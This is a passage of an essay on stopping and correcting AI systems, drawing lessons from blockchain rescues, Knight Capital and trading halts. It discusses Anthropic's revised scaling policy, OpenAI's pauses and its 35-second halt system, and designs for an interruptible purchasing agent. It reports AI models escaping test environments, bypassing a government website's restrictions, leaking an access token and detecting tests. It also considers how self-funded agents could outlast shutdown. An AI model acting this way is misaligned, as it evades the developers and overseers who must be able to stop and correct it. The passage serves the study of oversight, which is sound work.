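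Misplaced confidence causes a similar failure. Suppose the robot believes its action is 99% likely to be good, the true figure is 60%, and the overseer errs 5% of the time. Going by the table, the robot would act, overruling an overseer who knows better. Acting is really worth 2, whereas deferring would be worth 5.5.

The human in the game is also simpler than any real overseer, being one person who knows what the action is worth and can answer without time or effort. Ethereum's users could not agree in 2016 on whether reversing the theft was good, so calling either side's decision an error would have assumed an answer to the question they disputed. Real overseers also need time to decide. If waiting for an answer reduces the value of deferring by 1 in the first example, deferring stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 30% instead of 40%. And if the harm is complete before the human can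 reply, the off switch is useless, as it would have been for many Balancer depositors even if someone could still have paused their pools.

A smart contract always acts without asking for approval. The DAO's code paid the attacker without estimating whether its investors would approve, and anyone who wanted to influence the outcome had to intervene from outside. An AI model could in principle ask first, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it will, so for now the decision to stop it rests mainly with developers.

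### Anthropic's promise to pause

Blockchain communities promised not to intervene in their systems and were later tempted to. Several AI companies have promised roughly the opposite, that they would hold back their own systems if these became too dangerous, and their temptation is to carry on.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold, for example by becoming able to help people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI,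 that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that drops the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

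The main argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

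Williams and Freund report another reason, which fits the problem of time inconsistency well. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk.

### What the critics thought it had promised

Many outsiders believed that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort but do nothing that would interfere much with its business.

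The old promise had never been unconditional. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote, which originally applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause, saying Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Most readers still seem to have thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Probably few people had read the footnote, as with The DAO's terms.

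Anthropic's argument about competitors is sound if they really are close behind and less careful, but Anthropic states in its own policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Every developer that thinks it is more responsible than the others can make the same argument. Most developers probably do think this, and if they all accept the argument, none of them will pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in either of two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a convincing case for the model's safety. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were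 at least as good. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Under these conditions, a delay would disadvantage Anthropic least. The new promise is therefore easier to believe than the old one, because the company will have less reason to break it, but the new promise also covers much less. It no longer applies when a model is dangerous and the race is close, which is when outsiders would most want a developer to stop.

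Anthropic has replaced the general pledge with a list of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody would follow. They still worry that other companies will weaken their policies without offering the same transparency. They also say Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", because outside review of the risk reports is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

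Unlike Schelling's house buyer, Anthropic can release itself from either version, which weakens both. Its board must approve changes to the policy and consults a trust that the company set up, but nobody outside has to agree. By 26 May 2026 Anthropic had issued three further versions.

### OpenAI stops its own training

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's research models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI halted research jobs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let jobs resume one at a time after checking each. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage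 of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

The August statement also set a default for emergencies. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they don't have to settle whether the breach is real before stopping. By contrast, trading on THORChain reopened when its operators split 19 to 18 over the money stolen from Bybit.

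OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and said the new security standards had caused great cost and delay. That is some evidence that the company meant what it said, since an announcement alone would have required very little of it.

In the next incident, on 20 September, a research model reached the internet from a training environment that should have prevented this. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had every right to stop the model, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for about another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

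The resulting pause in training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future. On 28 September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behaviour.

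### The 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards the company now uses from training to release, including a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system connects every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

日本時事新聞 reports that the halt takes effect in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. It also reports that the 35-second delay occurs because the infrastructure temporarily stores the permission for a model to run, and that OpenAI is trying to cut the delay to zero.

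Control Room also stops the models' output if Control Room itself breaks down. Balancer's older pools had the opposite default and kept trading after the power to pause them expired.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, not from the first sign of trouble. If the alert and acknowledgement had taken as long as they did in September, and somebody had then decided to stop at once, the model would still have run for nearly 19 minutes. That is far less than almost three hours, but most of the remaining time depends on detection and human judgement.

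Control Room covers research. Once staff use a model for everyday work, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on automated filters, but it can still withdraw the model. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long-running tasks after problems emerged, and restored limited access once it had better safeguards. The company said real use reveals behaviour that earlier tests miss.

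OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what counted as a repair and when to start again. Its pauses show that a leading developer can tolerate stopping for days or weeks, but not that it would stop for a year, or while a competitor was about to overtake it. OpenAI seems to recognize the limits of acting alone, and in a policy statement it called for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. If a regulator enforced this requirement, training would stop unless the developer could justify continuing, but OpenAI so far offers only early guidelines.

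### Systems that nobody can recall

All these powers depend on the developer having the only copy of the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install that version or delete the old one.

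Releasing a model's weights is a credible commitment, even if the developer doesn't think of it that way. A hospital that builds a service on downloaded weights knows that the developer can't withdraw the model, raise its price or change its answers. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same system. Ethereum's early advertising offered users the same kind of assurance, but the assurance is more reliable with released weights because no group of validators can agree to change every copy at once.

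If a model's weights are stolen, its developer loses the power to stop it, just as it would by releasing them. Anthropic's policy treats stolen weights as one of the main ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A company that promises it can stop its model is therefore also promising to prevent theft, and Anthropic's own account suggests that no company can yet guarantee this against the most capable states.

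Another way to remove the off switch is to give an AI agent its own money. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by using other software. In 2025 researchers began to study "self-sovereign" agents, which hold their own private keys. The agent's software runs in a protected part of a processor and creates a key there that even the machine's owner can't read. The agent can then sign payments and rent the computers it needs. Its makers can't take its money, and they can truthfully tell users so.

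Such an agent may be easier to stop than its makers suggest. It needs a machine to run on, and the machine's owner can unplug it, although the agent's money could then be stuck as permanently as Parity's unless another copy of the key exists. If the agent has arranged a replacement machine elsewhere, unplugging one will not be enough, but people could still cut off its funds. An issuer such as Circle can freeze its tokens, and Arbitrum's council could move coins out of its account without the key. In that case, the powers that blockchain communities built to deal with thieves might be the only practical way to stop an AI agent, and those communities would face the same arguments about neutrality.

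### Promises made to the AI

A few proposals concern promises to the AI system itself. In 2025 some safety researchers suggested that developers should offer deals to models that might have unintended goals. A model that revealed such goals, or worked honestly in spite of them, would receive something it valued, such as computing time or a donation to a cause. The developer would learn about a problem it might otherwise have missed.

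A developer's offer to reward a model for revealing its goals is hard to believe because of time inconsistency. Once the model has revealed them, the developer no longer needs to give the reward. The model can't sue, and it usually can't check what it is told because the developer controls everything it sees. Developers also test models with invented situations, so a sincere offer may look like another test. Suppose the reward is worth 10 to the model and it loses 4 by revealing its goals, because the developer will then retrain it. The model gains by accepting only if it thinks the chance that the offer is genuine is above 40%. If the developer makes nine fake offers for every real one, that chance is only 10%, so the model has good reason to refuse them all.

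Schelling's remedies apply here too. An independent trustee could hold the payment, or the developer could build a public record of keeping its promises, which would appear in later models' training data. A smart contract could also hold the payment, but its security would depend on the people running the blockchain.

Anthropic made a more modest promise in November 2025, when it undertook to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists and to interview models before retiring them. Storing weights costs little, so the company has no strong reason to break this promise. The promise also doesn't make models harder to correct, because Anthropic can still withdraw a model, restrict it or train a successor that behaves differently. If anything, it should make withdrawal easier, because a model that expects to be stored has less reason to resist retirement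 than one that expects to be deleted. This assumes that the model prefers storage to deletion and believes the promise, and neither is certain.

A promise never to alter a model would take away the developer's ability to repair a flaw. The developer would then face the same choice as Ethereum's community did in 2016.

### Where the comparison with blockchains fails

The DAO's code didn't change its behaviour while Ethereum's developers discussed a fork to override it. The thief could read the discussion and react, but the thief was separate from the code. An AI model, however, may itself anticipate people's attempts to correct it. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't guarantee its safeguards will keep meeting its standards for preventing sabotage, because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". If a model can do this, its good behaviour in a test is weaker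 evidence that a correction has worked. After Ethereum's fork, by contrast, anyone could look up the balances and see that the money had moved.

Faults are also harder to isolate in a model than they were in Ethereum, where developers could list the accounts that held the stolen ether and leave all the others alone. An unwanted tendency in a model is usually spread across a vast number of weights that also support useful behavior. After the September incident, according to TechSpot, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with improvements. That is closer to a rollback than to the 2016 fork, because it discards useful training along with the fault.

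Going back to an earlier version of a model doesn't undo what the model has done. Blockchains have the same problem when assets leave the chain. Cronos could rewind its own ledger, but that couldn't bring back the ether that had reached Ethereum. An AI agent does much of its work outside any ledger, in other people's systems. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI model published a researcher's access token, a code that works like a password, in a public collection of software. OpenAI could cancel the token, but it couldn't retrieve copies of anything the token had exposed. Copies of the model itself are just as hard to retrieve once they have left the company.

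Users of a hosted AI model have much less freedom to leave than Ethereum's users had. People who rejected Ethereum's 2016 fork kept the old chain and all their coins on it. Someone who prefers the previous version of a hosted model can't keep it, because the developer holds the only copy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and paying customers got it back only because the company chose to restore it. Users of released weights can keep an old version indefinitely, but so can anyone who wants to misuse it. A developer can't give users that freedom and also keep the power to correct every copy. The fork avoided this conflict because the stolen coins on the old chain posed little danger to people on the new one, whereas an old copy of a dangerous model can harm people who never used it.

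A single AI company can also reach a decision more easily than Ethereum could. Ethereum's slowness made its promise believable. An AI company can decide in one meeting and stop a research model within a minute, so its users have little protection against a hasty or self-interested decision. But it can stop only its own models. If the danger comes from the whole industry, the companies have to agree with one another, and they have no shared software through which a majority could bind the rest.

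Finally, outsiders can see much less of what a deployed AI system does than of what happens on a public blockchain. Anyone could watch ether leaving The DAO, and independent experts were analysing the attack within hours. TechSpot reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. Outsiders still depend largely on what an AI developer chooses to publish to tell whether it has kept a promise to stop.

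## Rules for correctable AI that the cases support

Suppose 6,000 firms use the same AI agent to buy their supplies. It reads each firm's stock records, chooses a supplier, places the order and pays. One day, the company that runs the agent (the operator) installs a faulty update. The agent now treats a late delivery as a lost one and reorders the goods every few minutes until something arrives. If every firm has the update, the unwanted orders come to $500,000 a minute. Some firms run out of cash. Suppliers sell their last surgical gloves to firms that already have plenty, and hospitals can't get any.

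The figures are imaginary, but Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had a very similar accident on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server no longer checked whether it had already filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders to the market. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

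Knight had no procedure for halting the software when it malfunctioned. Before the market opened, staff received 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block new orders, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit.

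Neither Knight's software nor the imaginary agent resists correction, so the blockchain cases apply to them fairly directly. The same precautions would help against an agent that hid its behaviour or worked around a stop, but nobody could rely on them alone.

### Before the launch

The operator should tell customers in advance who can stop the agent and under what conditions. Arbitrum had declared its council's powers, which protected the council from a charge of bad faith, whereas Gnosis Chain had published no conditions for a rescue and faced complaints of unequal treatment. The contract for the purchasing agent might let the operator suspend ordering for up to 24 hours if the agent places several orders for one request. Firms would then know to keep another way of buying essentials. But customers may not read these terms, and the evidence for this rule is mostly complaints. Nobody has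 measured how much trust a declaration preserves.

The operator should also limit the agent's irreversible actions. A built-in delay saved The DAO's investors, whereas the thieves who robbed Bybit faced no delay. The operator could hold unusually large orders for an hour before sending them, and pay new suppliers only on delivery. Delays also hold up honest users, such as a hospital that needs gloves this morning, so small repeat orders should go straight through.

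Some limits work even if nobody notices a problem. Elem and Talmon describe a system called the Credible Layer, which the Linea blockchain adopted in January 2026. An application's programmers write down situations that should never occur. Linea's software then simulates each transaction before carrying it out and drops any that would lead to one of them. Similarly, a separate program could reject the purchasing agent's second order for goods already on their way. Knight had no such check, since nothing compared the orders leaving its software with those coming in. These checks stop only the mistakes their designers thought of.

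A gradual release limits how many firms a faulty update can reach. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes how the internet company changed its practice after global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. The company used to send many configuration changes to its whole network instantly, but it now releases most of them in steps, while software monitors the results and reverses any change that causes trouble. On one system, non-paying customers get each change first. If the purchasing agent's update went to 2% of firms first, the unwanted orders would come to $10,000 a minute instead of $500,000.

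| | Stopped after 45 minutes | Stopped after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Update sent to all firms at once | $22.5 million | $5 million |
| Update sent to 2% of firms first | $450,000 | $100,000 |

In this example, the gradual release prevents 98% of the damage however slowly people react, while the faster stop alone prevents 78%.

Cloudflare doesn't say how many outages its new method has prevented. The method also works only if the fault appears while few customers have the update. Knight had installed its new code in stages over several days, but the orders that triggered the fault didn't arrive until 1 August. An AI agent that behaves differently when it suspects a test might likewise look safe during a small trial.

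### The first ten minutes

Under a good design, a monitoring program detects at 9:04 that the agent is ordering the same goods repeatedly, and withdraws the new version's permission to place orders. By then 120 firms have placed about $40,000 of unwanted orders. The other 5,880 still have the previous version and notice nothing. If the program had missed the problem, any engineer on duty could have withdrawn the permission without asking anyone.

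The cases most clearly support giving a few people the power to override the system. In the cases that Elem and Talmon timed, keyholders acted far faster than voters. Small groups aren't always quick, but 6,000 firms could not have held a vote by 9:10.

The first step should also be narrow. At the 120 affected firms, the agent can still read stock records and draft orders for a person to approve. StakeWise recovered stolen tokens without disturbing other holders, whereas Berachain's halt stopped everyone's payments. Elem and Talmon report that the emergency committee at Curve, another blockchain exchange, has a mandate that lets it stop payouts of new tokens but not freeze deposits or withdrawals.

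A narrow stop may leave a way around it, as Sonic's freeze did. A suspended purchasing agent might already have placed standing orders with suppliers or passed its task to another agent. If engineers can't quickly tell which workarounds remain open, they should suspend the whole service and restore each part once they have checked it. Flow also halted everything first and narrowed the restrictions later.

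The people with the power to stop the agent need to practise doing so. Ethereum's attempted freeze in 2016 had a flaw its developers had missed, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026. Cloudflare's engineers reached their own systems through the company's security products, so a severe outage could lock them out of the tools they needed to end it. The company built backup access to 18 important services and held a drill for more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. The purchasing agent's operator could practise by suspending the service for a few volunteer firms each month without warning its engineers. Drills reveal broken tools, but we can't tell how much loss they prevent, because none of the cases lets us compare rehearsed teams with unrehearsed ones.

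Under a bad design, every firm gets the update at 9:00. By 9:10 the firms have placed $5 million of unwanted orders, and the operator first hears about it from a supplier. Nobody knows who is allowed to switch off a service that 6,000 customers pay for, so the engineers try to repair it while it runs. Knight's staff did this in 2012 when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old fault on those servers too. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if somebody has checked that it still works.

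### The first day

Once the agent has stopped ordering, a wider group should decide what happens next, as token holders did on Arbitrum. Under the good design, a committee of customers, suppliers and outside engineers meets that afternoon. It can either end or extend the suspension, a choice Sui's validators didn't have.

The committee also needs a default for when its members can't agree. A freeze on somebody's property should usually lapse unless the committee confirms it, because the owner suffers while the committee delays. A faulty program should stay off until the committee approves its return, because firms lose little by using the previous version. The blockchain votes are an imperfect guide to how well this would work, because they mostly decided who should get some coins. The committee would have to judge whether engineers had repaired a fault, and would depend on the operator for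 most of its information.

Going back to last week's version repairs the agent but doesn't cancel its orders. The operator therefore needs a complete record of what the agent ordered and whether each supplier has shipped it. Under the good design, the largest unwanted orders are still in their one-hour wait, and suppliers agree to cancel most of the others. Under the bad design, somebody stops the agent at 9:45, after it has placed $22.5 million of orders. Many of the goods are already on lorries, and nobody has a full list of them.

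Cancelling orders can hurt people who did nothing wrong. A small supplier may have bought materials or turned away another customer, and some of the suspended orders were genuine. Cronos did not say who would bear the loss remaining after its rollback, whereas Flow quickly cleared many of the innocent traders it had blocked. The purchasing agent's operator could set aside money for suppliers and keep staff available to approve urgent orders within an hour.

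A stop can also affect people who don't use the system. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (2020), a working paper from the EU's securities regulator, found that when a share's main exchange pauses trading, trading in that share also falls sharply on other exchanges that remain open, because investors wait for the main exchange to set a price. Similarly, if one purchasing agent is stopped, suppliers might distrust orders from all of them until they know which one has failed, so the operator should tell them quickly.

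### The first month

Within a month the operator should publish an account of what happened, as Arbitrum's council must after an intervention. It should also reconsider which emergency powers it needs, because powers that nobody reviews tend to last. Elem and Talmon cite Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Some Israeli laws may depend on the declaration, which would give lawmakers a reason to renew it.

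But a power can also end too soon, as it did in Balancer's older pools. Elem and Talmon would wait for evidence of safety, which could be formal verification (a mathematical proof that code meets its specification) or a long period in which nobody claims a reward for finding a critical flaw. They would also make emergency councils seek a new mandate periodically. After a year without a serious fault, the purchasing agent's operator might give up its right to hold back small repeat orders. The year would start again with each new version, because the old version's record is weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

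This rule offers less protection than it seems to. Balancer's older pools had run for years after several audits, which would have looked like good evidence of safety. A similar record would be even weaker evidence for an AI agent, which keeps meeting new products, suppliers and fraudsters even if nobody updates it. An operator could reasonably let its more intrusive powers lapse, but should be able to stop the agent for as long as the operator runs it.

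Under the bad design, customers and suppliers spend the month arguing over who owes what. The operator, embarrassed by the delay, gives itself the right to cancel any order at any time. That right would have shortened the first incident, but from then on every customer has to trust the operator not to abuse it.

### Who else could use the switch

If one engineer can stop the agent in seconds, so can anyone who steals that engineer's credentials. In the Radiant theft of October 2024, attackers took about $50 million after compromising hardware wallets, the devices that store people's keys. Radiant needed more than six hours from the start of the theft to revoke the compromised keys' authority.

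The operator can reduce this danger by separating the power to stop the agent from the power to change it. One engineer could suspend ordering, but restarting the agent or altering its instructions would take several people from different organizations. A thief with one stolen key could then cause an outage but couldn't make 6,000 firms buy from an accomplice.

The separation also limits what a court or government can demand. A court could make Oazo take a user's coins, but nobody can use a pause-only switch to redirect orders.

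However, a narrower switch can be more useful for persecution. A government that wanted to punish a newspaper would prefer a switch that cuts off one customer, since stopping 6,000 firms would cause an uproar. Emergency powers should therefore apply to versions, tools and types of order, not to named customers. This rule also comes closer to Buterin's idea of credible neutrality. If the operator has to suspend a particular firm, perhaps because criminals have taken over its account, it should give the firm a reason and a quick appeal.

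These limits do little to constrain an operator that can rewrite them without anyone else's approval, as Arbitrum's council could rewrite its own. Giving an outside organization one of the keys needed to make changes would help, though a determined government could pressure that organization too.

Customers may object that they need stability more than an override switch, since a firm that has dismissed its purchasing staff can't easily go back to ordering by hand. The operator can meet much of this need by giving notice of ordinary changes and keeping the previous version available for some months. A promise never to intervene would sound more reassuring but would be hard to keep after a serious fault.

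### Whether people would stop the agent too often

Stock exchanges offer the best evidence on frequent stops, because they pause trading often enough for researchers to measure the effects. In *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, Kasahara and Yamada (2026) studied the 500 largest companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021. On a typical day, about 9% of these stocks began the morning with a pause, usually about three minutes long.

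The Tokyo exchange pauses shares that are already moving sharply, so comparing them with other shares would be misleading. But it sets its triggers in yen, so some shares have to move by a larger percentage than others before a pause begins, for reasons unrelated to news about them. Kasahara and Yamada used this difference to isolate the effect of the pause. They found that pauses reduced later price swings and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. The benefits were smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling.

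*How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses on Nasdaq, an American exchange, helped traders work out prices but led to larger swings afterwards. The study compared trading before and after Nasdaq introduced the pause rule. Kasahara and Yamada argue that other market changes between those periods may have affected the result.

Tokyo's pauses seem to work because traders can keep submitting orders, and some use the time to trade against the sudden move. A pause in the purchasing agent should likewise let people act, for example by cancelling duplicate orders before suppliers ship them.

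Expecting a trading halt can make prices less stable. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found that prices swing more as the American market falls towards the level that stops all trading, which makes a halt more likely. They attribute this to investors rushing to sell while they still can. In January 2016, China introduced a halt that took effect when the market fell by 5%. It was triggered on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it, according to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. But Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found no such rush in another set of trading pauses. Trading slowed as prices approached the limit, whether or not traders could look up the limit in advance.

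Chen told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct signs of a market breaking down, not just a large fall in prices. For the purchasing agent, repeated orders for the same goods are a better trigger than high spending, because firms have good reason to buy more before a storm. A spending limit might also cause a rush if firms told their agents to order early.

Trading halts are only a rough guide to pausing AI. They mostly interrupt frightened people, who may calm down, while a software fault will still be there when the pause ends.

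### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making some of these precautions compulsory. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The safe state matters because a purchasing agent that stopped after paying but before ordering would leave its customer worse off. The article sets no time limit for stopping and doesn't specify who approves a restart or who compensates people harmed by the stop.

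These requirements do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the requirements probably would not cover the purchasing agent. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

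The European Commission has more power over the general-purpose AI models on which such agents run. *Article 93* lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to do this and to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Commission prefers to start with technical discussions, so this power is more likely to matter in the first month of an incident than in the first ten minutes. A recall would also do little about model weights that people had already downloaded.

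A legal duty does not guarantee that a company has working controls. When Knight's accident happened, an American rule already required brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that exceeded preset capital limits. Each year the chief executive had to certify that the firm's controls complied with the rule, but the SEC found that Knight's certificate for 2012 omitted that statement.
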